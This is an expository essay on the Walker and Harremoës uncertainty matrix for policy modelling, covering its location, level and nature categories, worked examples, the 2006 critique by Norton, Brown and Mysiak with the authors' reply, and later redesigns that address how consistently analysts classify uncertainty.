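# Do Analysts Classify Uncertainty the Same Way? Criticism and Reliability of the Location, Level and Nature Matrix

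## What the uncertainty matrix asks an analyst to decide

The uncertainty matrix is a table for classifying what analysts do not know when they advise on public policy. For each uncertainty, they decide where in the analysis it arises (its location), how great it is (its level), and whether it comes from limited knowledge or from variation in what they are studying (its nature). Walker, Harremoës and colleagues proposed the matrix in *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), and some later users call it the Walker and Harremoës, or W&H, framework. Walker was a professor of policy analysis at Delft University of Technology. Harremoës was a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, where he supervised the doctoral work of another co-author, Martin Krayer von Krauss. The other four co-authors worked at Dutch universities and a Dutch government institute.

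The uncertainty matrix was designed for people who do model-based decision support. When a government has several policies to choose from, these analysts build a model of the system the policies would affect, run each policy through it, and report how the outcomes the government cares about change. The model is usually a computer program, but it can also be a diagram of boxes and lines.

These analysts had no common vocabulary for uncertainty. Walker and six colleagues complained that some used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty while others used one term for different kinds, which made it hard for outsiders to work out what a study had done. Analysts called randomness in the system they studied "aleatory", "ontic" or "ontological" uncertainty, among other names. Some earlier classifications covered only location, some reduced all uncertainty to error, and some did not separate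 how deep an uncertainty was from where it came from. Walker's group wanted categories that would fit every kind of uncertainty in the literature, so they defined uncertainty very broadly, as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge of the system, an ideal that nobody reaches.

### Location, level and nature

The matrix has five locations. *Context* is the choice of what to include in the model and how to frame the problem. Analysts who assess a dam only for its effect on endangered fish have made a context choice before they calculate anything. *Model* uncertainty includes both model structure, meaning the variables and relationships that analysts choose to represent the system, and model technical uncertainty, meaning bugs and hardware faults. *Inputs* are the data that describe the system and the outside forces that affect it, such as population growth. *Parameters* are the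 constants in the model. Some, like π, are beyond dispute. Analysts must take the others from past experience or calibrate them, which means adjusting them until the model reproduces historical data. The last location, *outcomes*, is the total uncertainty that the other four pass on to the model's results.

*Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking* (Walker and Marchau, 2003), the introduction to the journal issue that carried the matrix, describes a forecast for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport that shows why location matters. In 1995 the Dutch parliament decided to limit the airport to 44 million passengers a year, which was expected to be enough until at least 2015. The forecasting model tied passenger numbers to gross domestic product, and the forecasters ran it with three different rates of economic growth. Through 1999 growth stayed closest to the slowest of the three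 rates, yet traffic exceeded even the forecast based on the fastest. Airline hubs, an alliance between KLM and Northwest, and European deregulation had broken the old link between national income and flying. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty in an input, the growth rate, but the forecast failed because of the model's structure.

The levels run along a scale from determinism, where the analyst knows everything exactly, to total ignorance, where people do not even know that they do not know. The matrix has columns only for the three levels in between, since there is nothing to write under either extreme.

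*Statistical uncertainty* is uncertainty that probabilities can adequately describe, such as measurement error. Walker and colleagues warn that an analyst who considers only this level assumes that the relationships in the model are roughly right and that the calibration data resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. *Scenario uncertainty* begins where analysts can list what might happen but have no good basis for saying how likely each possibility is. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences*, which applies the matrix, Krayer von Krauss (2006) gives the example of antibiotics in animal feed. Scientists knew that bacteria could become resistant, but not how quickly or how far. *Recognised ignorance* is a deeper level, where analysts know that they poorly understand the mechanisms and perhaps cannot even list the outcomes. His example is mad cow disease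 in Britain in 1986, when there were no historical data on the disease and nobody was sure what had contaminated the cattle feed. Scientists discovered only about a decade later that people could catch a form of the disease, so any 1986 estimate of its eventual cost would have left out some of the largest items.

Krayer von Krauss defines the levels by whether the analyst knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. An analyst who knows both faces statistical uncertainty, one who knows only the outcomes faces scenario uncertainty, and one who knows neither faces ignorance. This test is useful, but it differs slightly from the 2003 wording, which also considers how well analysts understand the mechanism. The two criteria can lead to different classifications. For example, doctors can know from trials how often a drug works without knowing why, which would be statistical uncertainty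 judged by the probabilities but another level judged by the mechanism.

The nature dimension has only two categories. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from imperfect knowledge, and research may reduce it. *Variability uncertainty* comes from inherent variation, which Walker and colleagues trace to the randomness of natural processes, individual human behaviour, the dynamics of societies, and surprises in technology. They illustrate the difference with a coin. Someone who throws a fair coin knows that heads comes up half the time but still cannot predict the next throw, because of variability. If the coin may be biased, there is also epistemic uncertainty about how often heads comes up. The distinction matters when deciding whether to fund more research. However, research sometimes increases epistemic uncertainty by uncovering unsuspected complications, and Walker and colleagues acknowledged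 that analysts may find it hard to tell exactly which part of an uncertainty they can reduce.

### The grid, and a rain gauge

The matrix puts the locations down the side, with the levels and natures across the top. Blank, and with the subdivisions that Walker and colleagues describe, it looks like this:

| Location | Level: statistical uncertainty | Level: scenario uncertainty | Level: recognised ignorance | Nature: epistemic uncertainty | Nature: variability uncertainty |
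|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | | | | |
| Model: structure | | | | | |
| Model: technical | | | | | |
| Inputs: driving forces | | | | | |
| Inputs: system data | | | | | |
| Parameters | | | | | |
| Outcomes | | | | | |

An analyst works along each row and enters a tag, meaning a category on one dimension, for every uncertainty found there. One row can hold several uncertainties, and one uncertainty can take more than one tag on the same dimension, since part of it may be statistical and part of it deeper. The authors suggest numbering the entries to keep track. Harmoni-CA's *Guidance 1 Uncertainty Analysis* (2005), a handbook for water managers that adapts the grid, points out that the matrix really has three dimensions and that level and nature sit side by side only for graphical convenience. Without numbers or a similar device, a reader who sees crosses under statistical, scenario,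 epistemic and variability in one row cannot tell which level goes with which nature.

Krayer von Krauss gives a simple example. A researcher estimates the average yearly rainfall at one spot and reports, with 95 per cent confidence, 30 mm a year, give or take 4 mm. Krayer von Krauss names three sources of uncertainty: the gauge may be inaccurate, the researcher may misread it, and rainfall differs from year to year. He classes the first two as epistemic, because a better gauge and more care would reduce them, and the third as variability, because the weather is chaotic and better equipment would not change that.

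He tags only the nature of each, but the location and level follow from the 2003 definitions. All three concern data about the system and look statistical. Filling a second row requires adding a decision to the example, so suppose a town wants to use the average to size a reservoir that will serve it for forty years. The future climate now matters too. It is a driving force outside the town's control, and planners can describe several plausible climates but have no good grounds for giving each a probability. This uncertainty is mixed in nature because climate science is incomplete and societies' future emissions are unpredictable.

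| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic uncertainty | Variability uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: system data | Gauge error; reading error; yearly variation | | | Gauge error; reading error | Yearly variation |
| Inputs: driving forces | | Future climate | | Future climate | Future climate |

The outcomes row, which the table omits, would collect all four.

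Even these tags are open to argument, because the tag for yearly variation depends on whether the analyst is asking about next year's rain or the long-run average. If the town wants to know how much rain will fall next year, no length of record removes the uncertainty. But the researcher set out to measure the long-run average, and for that more years do help. If yearly totals have a standard deviation of 10 mm, the years are independent and the climate holds steady, the standard error of an average over *n* years is 10/√*n* mm. It is 2 mm after 25 years, which gives roughly the 4 mm margin in the example, and 1 mm after 100 years, which halves the margin. Uncertainty about the average therefore looks epistemic, because it shrinks as data come in.

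The gauge has a similar problem, because wind carries drops past it and a gauge on an exposed hillside catches less rain than falls. If someone has compared it with a sheltered gauge, the analyst knows the size and spread of the shortfall, and "statistical" is a fair description. Without that comparison, the analyst knows little more than the direction of the error, and "scenario" is at least as good.

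Analysts who fill in the matrix face the same sort of choice. Riley and Thompson (2017), in *An Uncertainty Analysis of Wildfire Modeling*, drew on their own experience and the published literature to classify the uncertainties in the models that American fire managers use. They classified fire physics as recognised ignorance and placed it under context, because fire scientists did not yet know which physical processes make a wildfire spread. They then noticed that every other uncertainty in the chapter could go in the same place, since all the models rest on that missing physics. They judged that such a table would be of little use, so they classified the remaining uncertainties as they appear in the models now in use, and put the equations for how fast a fire spreads under model structure. Their decision was sensible, but the definitions did not require it, and two other analysts with the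 same knowledge could have classified every uncertainty the same way as fire physics.

### What the matrix was for

Walker and colleagues meant the matrix to be a heuristic at the start of a project, for thinking about what might be missing, and a checklist during the analysis. Afterwards, reviewers could fill it in again to catch what the original team had overlooked. Published with the results, it would show policymakers and the public where the analysis was weak. Walker and colleagues also hoped it would help people decide where to spend research money, for instance on better data or a better model. They expected the shared vocabulary to improve communication among analysts and, in time, trust in them.

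They acknowledged some of the matrix's limits. A tag does not measure importance, since deep ignorance about a minor component may matter less than a statistical error in a major one. To judge importance, analysts need a separate sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the results move when one element changes. A completed matrix describes one moment and goes out of date, and filling one in thoroughly can be a lot of work. In 2003 they had not yet tried the matrix on a case, which they described as the next step.

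They also deliberately restricted it to what they called the modellers' view, the uncertainty surrounding the results of an analysis. Policymakers face another kind, about how to value those results. The town's engineers can estimate how much water a reservoir would supply and how much farmland it would drown, but the council may still be unsure how to weigh one against the other, or how its successors will. The matrix includes values under context, because they shape how people frame the problem, but it has no row for how people weigh the outcomes at the end. Yet Walker's farewell lecture at Delft, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), lists the weights that policymakers and other stakeholders place on outcomes among the locations of the 2003 paper. The missing row is a serious gap for disputes that are partly about values, since the people involved could agree on every tag and still disagree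 about what to do.

### Agreement, correctness and usefulness

The matrix is reliable if analysts working separately classify the same uncertainty the same way. Researchers can test this by asking several people to classify the same list of uncertainties and then calculating an agreement coefficient, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

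Agreement between analysts does not show that their tag is correct, which is a question of validity. Two analysts with the same statistical training may both tag an uncertainty as statistical because they learned to look for no other kind. Disagreement can be more informative. If two analysts understand an uncertainty in the same way and each insists that only one tag fits, at least one of them is wrong when their tags differ. But the matrix permits several tags at once, so one analyst may have recorded the epistemic part of an uncertainty and the other the variable part, in which case both are right.

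Validity is also harder to test, because the analyst needs something to check a tag against. The statistical tag is the easiest to check. If an analyst's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value only 60 per cent of the time over many cases, the probabilities did not describe the uncertainty adequately. The epistemic tag is much harder to check. It suggests that research could reduce the uncertainty, but a study that increases the uncertainty does not refute the tag, because Walker and colleagues expect that to happen sometimes.

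Filling in the matrix might be useful even if the resulting classifications were neither reliable nor valid. An engineer who reaches the recognised ignorance column might realise that nobody on the team understands a key mechanism, which is worth knowing even if a colleague would have ticked the next column. Krayer von Krauss reports a similar result from his interviews with experts on genetically modified crops. They used the concepts inconsistently but raised deeper uncertainties than the statistical ones that scientists usually report. In *Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?”*, which answers critics who found the definitions too loose, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) name the matrix's major uses as consciousness-raising, systematic reflection and communication.

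The first two of those can still work when analysts disagree a good deal over tags. Communication requires more agreement, because someone who reads "scenario uncertainty" in a report has to be able to assume that the writer meant the same thing by it. Otherwise, the confusion of terms that prompted the 2003 paper remains under new names. Using the tags to direct research money also requires them to be correct, because a town that mistakes variability for ignorance will pay for studies that cannot predict how much rain will fall next year.

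## The 2006 criticism by Norton, Brown and Mysiak and the authors' reply

The journal that published the matrix printed a criticism of it three years later, along with a reply from six of the matrix's seven authors. In *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006) agreed that people who build models for policymakers need a systematic way to deal with uncertainty. They also thought the matrix was good on location, since it separates uncertainty about a model's structure from uncertainty about its inputs. But they doubted that one framework could serve every discipline and did not think this one gave analysts enough to work with.

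### Categories without methods

Norton, Brown and Mysiak's main complaint was that the 2003 paper does not pair its categories with methods of analysis. An analyst who has classified the future climate as scenario uncertainty still needs to know what to do about it. This criticism is mostly fair. Walker and colleagues did recommend sensitivity analysis as a next step, and they said that very uncertain situations call for plans that work in many different futures or are easy to change. But a reader could not look up a cell of the matrix and find a method for it.

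The critics did, however, judge the paper against a broader aim than it had stated. They quoted its aim as providing "a systematic treatment of uncertainty in decision support", but left out the words that limited this aim to a conceptual framework for such a treatment. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues repeated the shortened quotation in their reply without correcting it.

They defended the matrix by dividing the treatment of uncertainty into four tasks. Analysts have to identify and communicate uncertainties, work out how they spread through the model's calculations, judge whether the knowledge is good enough for the case, and determine what the uncertainties mean for the decision. The matrix is mainly for identifying and communicating. It could help the engineers in the reservoir example notice that the future climate is uncertain, but they could not use it to work out how far a drier climate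 would lower the water, whether their data were good enough for designing a dam, or whether the council should build a bigger one.

By then some of the matrix's authors had begun to connect it to methods. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, now called PBL, used the matrix in its guidance on uncertainty, alongside a checklist and a set of tools. Van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues (2004) compiled the tools in *Tool Catalogue for Uncertainty Assessment*. The online edition, PBL's *Toolcatalogus*, has a table of which tools suit which kinds and locations of uncertainty, with a warning not to read it too strictly. Monte Carlo analysis, for example, runs a model many times with values drawn at random from probability distributions. It seems to suit uncertain inputs and parameters, but an analyst can also use it on model structure by adding a switch that picks at random between rival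 equations.

In *Uncertainty in the environmental modelling process*, Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2007) did the same for water managers. They reviewed 14 methods and matched them to locations and levels of uncertainty. For driving forces such as climate, their list includes error equations for statistical uncertainty and scenario analysis for scenario uncertainty. No method covers every cell of the matrix, so they advise using several in any study.

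The objection therefore holds against the 2003 paper, but not against the matrix as its authors later used it. Linking tags to methods also makes unreliable tags a bigger problem, because two analysts who tag the climate differently may then analyse it differently too.

### Goals, criteria and preferences

Norton and colleagues also objected to the modellers' view because some of the most important uncertainties may arise before anyone builds a model or after it has run. Suppose a council wants a healthy river. Somebody has to turn that goal into a criterion, such as whether trout can breed, and then into something a model can calculate, such as the oxygen in the water. The river could meet the oxygen target and still have no trout. After the model runs, a cost-benefit analysis may combine the preferences of anglers, farmers and taxpayers into one figure, and analysts can do this in more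 than one way.

Krayer von Krauss and colleagues called the charge of omission perhaps the most serious, since they had set out to be comprehensive. They replied that the matrix already has a place for the translation of goals. Modellers who replace a verbal description with variables assume that the two are equivalent, and doubt about that assumption is uncertainty about model structure. This answer is possible, but the 2003 paper suggests a different row, because it treats the choice of which outcomes to estimate as part of the context. Using oxygen to measure a river's health seems to be such a choice.

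They dealt with extrapolation in a similar way. The critics had pointed out that nobody can evaluate a model's predictions for conditions far outside its calibration data without new experiments or untested assumptions. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues answered that this could be scenario uncertainty about the model structure, inputs and parameters, and therefore about the outcomes. The matrix can therefore accommodate the problem, but an analyst has four rows to consider. Such flexible definitions help answer the criticism that the matrix is incomplete, but they also make it harder for two people to fill it in the same way.

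The reply does not address how analysts combine preferences. This is a real limit of scope but not an oversight, because Walker and colleagues had openly set aside the question of how to value outcomes.

### Confidence, ignorance and bounds

Norton and colleagues argued that the order of the level scale is a problem if uncertainty means a lack of confidence. For example, an engineer might plan a dam over an undiscovered geological fault, completely confident that the ground is sound. She would be at the certain end of a scale of confidence, but at the opposite end of the matrix's scale, in total ignorance. This kind of ignorance is therefore not an extreme degree of doubt.

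Krayer von Krauss and colleagues treated this as a complaint about imprecise definitions and did not answer the argument. They could have pointed out that the 2003 paper defines uncertainty as distance from complete knowledge, not as a feeling. Refsgaard and colleagues describe both the view that uncertainty is a decision maker's state of confidence and the view that it is a property of the knowledge available at the time. On the second view, the scale is in a sensible order, with the undiscovered fault at the far end.

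Refsgaard and colleagues nevertheless chose the confidence view in their own work and separated ignorance from uncertainty, following earlier work by Brown, one of the critics. At least one author of the 2003 matrix paper, Jeroen van der Sluijs, also co-wrote the 2007 paper, which took a version of the critics' position.

Whether a level tag records an analyst's confidence or the state of the science affects the columns that analysts do fill in, even though the matrix has no column for total ignorance. Suppose two hydrologists read the same studies of drought, and only one trusts the published probabilities. If the tag records confidence, "statistical" is right for her and "scenario" is right for the other. If it records the state of the science, they disagree about hydrology, and at least one has misjudged the evidence. The 2003 definitions fit the second reading better, but each hydrologist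 still has to rely on her own judgement of the science.

Norton and colleagues' more technical criticism of the levels was that probability is not the only exact way to describe uncertainty. Analysts can instead set *bounds*, which divide values into possible and impossible. *Rough sets* add a doubtful category in between, and *fuzzy sets* grade values by degrees from possible to impossible.

Errors given as bounds add up differently from errors given as standard deviations. If a manufacturer guarantees only that each of two pipes is within 1 cm of its stated length, their combined length can be wrong by up to 2 cm. If instead each length has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the combined length has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 cm, and there is no strict limit on its error. Norton and colleagues noted that bounds constrain the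 spread but the spread does not imply bounds. For a single pipe, a guarantee of 1 cm either way means that the standard deviation cannot exceed 1 cm, but a standard deviation of 1 cm does not limit the largest error.

The matrix has no obvious column for the manufacturer's guarantee. The guarantee gives no probabilities, so it does not look statistical. Under Krayer von Krauss's test it is scenario uncertainty, because the plumber knows the possible lengths but not their probabilities. But the 2003 paper describes scenario uncertainty as a range of discrete possibilities produced by poorly understood mechanisms, and what determines a pipe's length is well understood. The reply does not mention bounds or fuzzy sets, so it leaves this objection unanswered.

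### Effects that do not add up

The most far-reaching criticism concerns how uncertainties combine. Norton and colleagues argued that the effects of inputs and parameters in a non-linear model may be so entangled that nobody can say how much of the uncertainty in a prediction comes from each. They warned against assuming that each uncertainty contributes its own share to the uncertainty in the result, an assumption the matrix can encourage by listing uncertainties one by one.

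A simple multiplication shows the problem. Suppose a town's daily water demand is its population times the water each resident uses per day. Planners expect 100,000 residents, give or take 20,000, and 150 litres each, give or take 50. They treat population as an input and water use per resident as a parameter. The table shows the town's daily demand in millions of litres.

| Population | 100 litres each | 150 litres each | 200 litres each |
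|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 120,000 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

If use stays at 150 litres, uncertainty about population changes demand by up to 3 million litres either way. If population stays at 100,000, uncertainty about use changes it by up to 5 million. Demand can range from 8 to 24 million litres, but adding the two separate effects to the baseline of 15 million gives a range of 7 to 23 million. Both ends are a million litres too low because the sum omits the product of the two deviations, 20,000 residents times 50 litres, which can't be attributed to the input or the parameter alone.

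The two quantities might also be related. If a bigger town would have more flats and fewer gardens, a high population would go with low use per resident. In the extreme case, where 120,000 residents use 100 litres each and 80,000 use 200, demand ranges from 12 to 16 million litres, which is narrower than the range from population alone. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues accepted the critics' point and agreed that uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another.

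Probabilities give the same result. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the population divided by its mean, and *b* the same ratio for use per resident. If the two are independent, the variance of demand, divided by the square of its mean, is

*a*² + *b*² + *a*²*b*²

The last term is the interaction. Refsgaard and colleagues give the standard equation for errors in a product, which leaves this term out, and they say it is valid only when errors are normally distributed, uncorrelated and relatively small, with ratios below 0.3. The missing term makes up about 4 per cent of the variance if both ratios are 0.3, and a third if both are 1. Their example of a completed matrix, with uncertainties rated as small, medium or large, ends in a row labelled "SUM". They suggest that analysts might use the error equations to fill it in, but they also say that the conditions for those equations seldom hold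 in complex models.

The same arithmetic limits what the matrix can show about a disagreement. Suppose Anna forecasts 80,000 residents using 100 litres each, while Ben forecasts 120,000 using 200. Their totals are 8 and 24 million litres, a gap of 16 million. If Anna adopts Ben's population figure first, her forecast rises by 4 million, so population accounts for a quarter of the gap. If she adopts his figure for use per resident first, her forecast rises by 8 million, and population accounts for the remaining half. The matrix can correctly show that Anna and Ben disagree about an input and a parameter, but there may be no single answer to how much each matters.

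Anna and Ben have at least stated both of their figures. Analysts who have only data on the final result face a harder problem. Renard, Kavetski and colleagues (2010) studied it in *Understanding predictive uncertainty in hydrologic modeling*, using models that predict river flow from rainfall. They asked whether hydrologists can distinguish errors in the rainfall data from errors in the model's structure. They started with a toy problem in which each observation is the sum of two unknown numbers plus random noise. More observations improve the estimate of the sum but can't identify the two numbers, because any pair with the same sum fits equally well. An analyst who already knows one of the numbers fairly precisely from another source can estimate the other from the data.

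In a more realistic test, Renard and colleagues took five years of daily rainfall from a catchment in New South Wales and used one model to generate river flows from it. They added errors to the rainfall and flow data, then fitted a different model to part of the record. Since they knew the true rainfall, they could check whether the fitting recovered the errors. When they supplied only vague information about the rainfall data's quality, structural errors distorted the estimates of rainfall error, making their spread up to four times too large. The fitted model still predicted river flow reliably. In the matrix's terms, the outcomes row was about right, but the rows above it were wrong. With precise and accurate information about the quality of the data, they could separate the two kinds of error.

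In *Toward a reliable decomposition of predictive uncertainty in hydrological modeling*, Renard, Kavetski and colleagues (2011) later used independent estimates of data quality to separate the sources of uncertainty in a real case, where structural errors appeared to dominate. So the critics were right that the sources can be impossible to separate using the model's results alone, but outside evidence sometimes makes it possible.

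Walker and colleagues had seen part of this problem in 2003. They observed that a simple model leaves most of the uncertainty in its structure, whereas a complicated one may fit past data closely but leave most of the uncertainty in its parameters. Two teams studying the same river could put much of their uncertainty in different rows because they had built different models. They never suggested adding up the entries in the matrix. The matrix is still useful as a checklist despite the objection, but a completed matrix can't be read as a breakdown of the total uncertainty.

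### Broad definitions and inconsistent use

Norton and colleagues' most general objection was that researchers use the word "uncertainty" differently. Some use it to mean doubt, while others also apply it to imprecise measurements and randomness, and some treat ignorance as its extreme form. The critics thought that clearer writing would not resolve these differences, because they are deeply established in each discipline. Some social scientists would even reject the 2003 paper's starting point, that complete deterministic knowledge is the ideal. In their view, pursuing that ideal discourages people from asking who is exaggerating or suppressing uncertainty, whether intentionally or not.

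The critics concluded from this that the matrix would be difficult to apply across disciplines, but they had not tested whether different people apply it alike. The matrix's own authors acknowledged the problem of consistency most plainly. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues explained that they had kept the definitions broad on purpose, so that each discipline could keep its local meanings within a common scheme, but conceded that this breadth makes the matrix difficult to apply consistently in the short term. Without precise, agreed definitions, they wrote, it was hard to tell whether the experts on genetically modified crops had disagreed or had only interpreted the terms differently.

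This concession weakens the case for using the matrix to diagnose disagreements more than anything the critics wrote. The authors wanted a unified vocabulary but also definitions loose enough to accommodate local meanings. These aims conflict, and in their reply the authors say only that they hope a common framework will lead to agreed definitions later.

In the meantime, they suggested asking experts to justify their opinions, which they thought would partly solve the problem. Suppose an agronomist tags the spread of a herbicide-resistant weed as statistical uncertainty and an ecologist tags it as scenario uncertainty. If the agronomist explains that field trials give a usable probability and the ecologist answers that the trials were too small, they disagree about the evidence. But the agronomist might instead say that she chose "statistical" because the rate of spread is a number, and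 admit that she couldn't put a probability on it either. Then they differ only over what "statistical" means. Because the tags are the same in both cases, only the explanations can show which kind of disagreement it is.

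## Overlaps between locations and levels, and later redesigns

Analysts can also tag the same uncertainty differently because the categories overlap. Walker and colleagues sometimes describe the same thing under two headings, so a careful reader can defend either one. Later authors, including some of the original seven, redrew the categories, removing some overlaps and introducing others.

### Overlaps in the 2003 paper

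Walker and colleagues define context as the identification of the system's boundary, meaning which parts of the world the model covers and how completely, but they also list the boundary among the things that model structure uncertainty is about. If the engineers planning the reservoir leave groundwater out of their model and later wonder whether they should have included it, their doubt belongs under context because it concerns where they drew the boundary. It also belongs under model structure because they omitted a flow of water that may change the answer.

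*Uncertainty Analysis*, the Harmoni-CA handbook by Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues, describes a Danish case that shows how much can fall into this gap. In 2000 the County of Copenhagen asked five groups of consultants which parts of a 175 km² area were most vulnerable to groundwater pollution. All five worked from the same database but produced substantially different maps. One group judged vulnerability by how far the groundwater level rose and fell over a year, assuming that larger swings meant more exchange with surface water. Several used a scoring system called DRASTIC but changed its weights and added criteria of their own. The groups even arrived at different figures for average rainfall and the thickness of the geological layers.

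Refsgaard and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the consultants' conceptual models. An analyst using the matrix could place this under context, because the consultants had different ideas of what makes an aquifer vulnerable, or under model structure, because they represented the movement of water differently. The distinction matters to the county because officials can settle what they mean by "vulnerable" in a meeting but need fieldwork to find out how the water moves.

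The 2003 definitions also allow analysts to place external forces, such as the future climate, under either context or inputs. Context uncertainty includes the external economic, environmental, political, social and technological situation, while inputs include the external forces that drive change in the system. In the reservoir example, the future climate was listed under inputs, as a driving force. Refsgaard and colleagues put it under context, next to future farming practice, when they filled in a matrix for a study of nitrate pollution.

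Other boundaries between locations are equally unclear. Walker and colleagues count mathematical algorithms as part of the model's structure, but they count design errors in algorithms as technical uncertainty. They also explicitly say that an analyst may treat a regular pattern, such as the seasons, as either part of the model structure or a separate input.

The outcomes row overlaps with all the others because it holds their accumulated effect. This causes little confusion for a reader who knows that the row is a total, but the analyst still has to pick a level for it. The reservoir's yield, for example, has statistical uncertainty from the rain gauge and scenario uncertainty from the climate. One analyst might tick both columns and another only the scenario column. Calculation seldom shows which level is right because, as Refsgaard and colleagues point out, it is very difficult to carry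 a mixture of statistical and qualitative uncertainty through a model rigorously.

Level and nature also overlap. Walker and colleagues divide ignorance into reducible ignorance, which research may resolve, and irreducible ignorance, where no research can provide enough knowledge of the essential relationships. But they also explain the difference between epistemic and variability uncertainty by whether research can help. Suppose an ecologist believes that nobody will find out why a fish population collapsed, because the evidence is gone. Her uncertainty is irreducible, which suggests variability, yet it comes from missing knowledge and not from anything that varies. An analyst could still classify it as epistemic, since Walker and colleagues wrote in 2003 only that research *may* reduce epistemic uncertainty, but then reducibility would no longer separate the two natures.

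An analyst who is unsure how to classify an uncertainty can put it in two categories. This keeps her from being wrong but makes the classification less informative. If half the uncertainties in a study are classified under both context and model structure, a reader learns little about where the analysis is weak.

### Redrawing the locations

In their 2007 version, Refsgaard and colleagues placed the boundary under context alone and limited model structure to incomplete understanding and simplified description of the processes in the model. The groundwater doubt would therefore go under context. However, they left outside forces in both places. They also widened technical uncertainty, which in 2003 had meant software and hardware faults, to include the model's resolution in space and time. This created a new overlap with model structure. Dividing a valley into squares one kilometre wide is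 a technical choice by this definition, but it also simplifies the description of the valley, which is a matter of structure.

The PBL guidance has different rows again. It puts inputs and driving forces inside the model, next to structure and parameters, and adds separate rows for data and for expert judgement. The expert judgement row is useful because stories about the future and advice from specialists often do not come from a model. But a rainfall record fed into a model now fits two rows, because measurements used in a study count as data and data fed into a model count as model inputs.

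Warmink, Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models*, focused more directly on getting consistent answers. They complained that analysts could rarely compare the results of two uncertainty analyses because there were so many frameworks. They adapted an existing framework to make the identification of uncertainties more objective, and demonstrated their method in two case studies.

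The method relies on decision trees, one for each dimension. Thompson and Warmink (2017), in *Natural Hazard Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, give a modified version for people who model wildfires, floods and similar hazards. To find the location, the analyst answers yes or no to a series of questions:

- Is the uncertainty inside the model boundary?
- Does it concern technical or numerical aspects?
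- Does it relate to data that describe a place or a driving force in a particular run of the model?
- Is it a value fixed in advance, which nothing in the model changes?

An uncertainty outside the boundary is context, and the other questions separate technical uncertainty, inputs, parameters and model structure. In the level tree, as in Krayer von Krauss's test, analysts answer questions about probabilities first and then about possible outcomes. There is no outcomes row, so analysts cannot enter the same uncertainty both at its source and in the total.

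The biggest change is a rule that each uncertainty must have exactly one location, one level and one nature. If an uncertainty seems to belong under both context and model structure, Thompson and Warmink regard it as badly described. The analyst should describe it more precisely or split it, and then go through the trees again. For example, uncertainty about the future climate could become two entries, one for whether the planners considered a wide enough range of climates and another for the rainfall figures used in a given run.

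This deals with double tags, but it moves the judgement to an earlier step, where analysts decide what counts as one uncertainty. One analyst might split the future climate into future emissions, the climate's response to them and the effect on local rain, while a colleague keeps it whole. Every entry on both lists could fit a single class, yet nobody could match the lists line by line. Agreement coefficients only work when people classify the same items. A researcher could give everyone the same finished list, but the test would then skip the step where analysts have the most freedom.

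The first question in the location tree is also open to interpretation. The climate is outside a reservoir model, but figures for future rainfall enter the model as data. An analyst thinking of the climate would answer "no" and stop at context, while one thinking of the figures would answer "yes" and arrive at inputs.

Thompson and Warmink also classify two similar gaps in knowledge differently in their own example, a short matrix for wildfires and the debris flows that can follow them. They put gaps in the equations for fire spread under model structure, but they put the role of ash in starting debris flows, which scientists understand very poorly, under context because it probably influences the assumptions behind the models. Both are gaps in the understanding of a physical process, which was how Walker and colleagues explained uncertainty about model structure. Judging by the trees, the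 difference may arise because the models contain equations for fire spread but perhaps nothing about ash. If so, a modeller could move the uncertainty from context to model structure by adding a crude term for ash, without learning anything new about it.

Thompson and Warmink give the choice between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional model as an example of context, and the choice between an empirical formula and a description of the underlying process as an example of model structure. It is hard to see how these two choices differ in kind. They admit that the borders between classes cause difficulty in practice and lead to discussion about the exact classification, but they think the strict definitions in the trees help.

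In his 2011 farewell lecture, Walker listed four locations: external forces, the system model, the outcomes and the weights on outcomes. Unlike the original list, this one gives external forces a single location. But it has no location for context, although he said in the same lecture that formulating the problem is the key to a project's success.

The table lists the locations in each version.

| 2003 matrix | Refsgaard and colleagues | PBL | Thompson and Warmink | Walker |
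|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Context | Context | Context | None |
| Model: structure | Model: structure | Model: structure | Model structure | System model |
| Model: technical | Model: technical | Model: technical | Model technical | Not separate |
| Inputs: driving forces | Inputs: driving forces | Model: inputs | Input | External forces |
| Inputs: system data | Inputs: system data | Data, or model: inputs | Input | Not separate |
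| Parameters | Model: parameters | Model: parameters | Parameters | System model |
| Outcomes | Model outputs | Outputs | None | Outcomes |
| None | None | Expert judgement | None | Weights on outcomes |

### Redrawing the levels

The 2003 paper separates statistical from scenario uncertainty by probabilities, by mechanisms, and by whether the outcomes form a continuous range or a set of distinct possibilities. An uncertainty that looks statistical on one of these tests but not on another has no clear place in the matrix.

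Refsgaard and colleagues rebuilt the scale on a taxonomy by Brown, one of the 2006 critics. The taxonomy classifies uncertainty by whether people know all the possible outcomes and whether they know the probabilities. They also added a fourth column, *qualitative uncertainty*, for when people can't give undisputed probabilities but can still judge how strong the evidence is for each outcome. Their handbook reproduces a twelve-point scale for such judgements, which Weiss based on legal practice. It runs from "impossible" through "hunch", "reasonable suspicion" and "clear indication" to "beyond any doubt".

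The new column lets analysts record a judgment they can often make. Planners may be unable to give a drier climate a probability but still think the evidence for it is better than the evidence for a wetter one. In 2003 they would have had to call this scenario uncertainty, which would have left out that comparison. But most people who write scenarios have some opinion about which are more plausible, so it is now hard to separate the scenario and qualitative columns. Refsgaard and colleagues rated the future climate under more than one type in their nitrate example.

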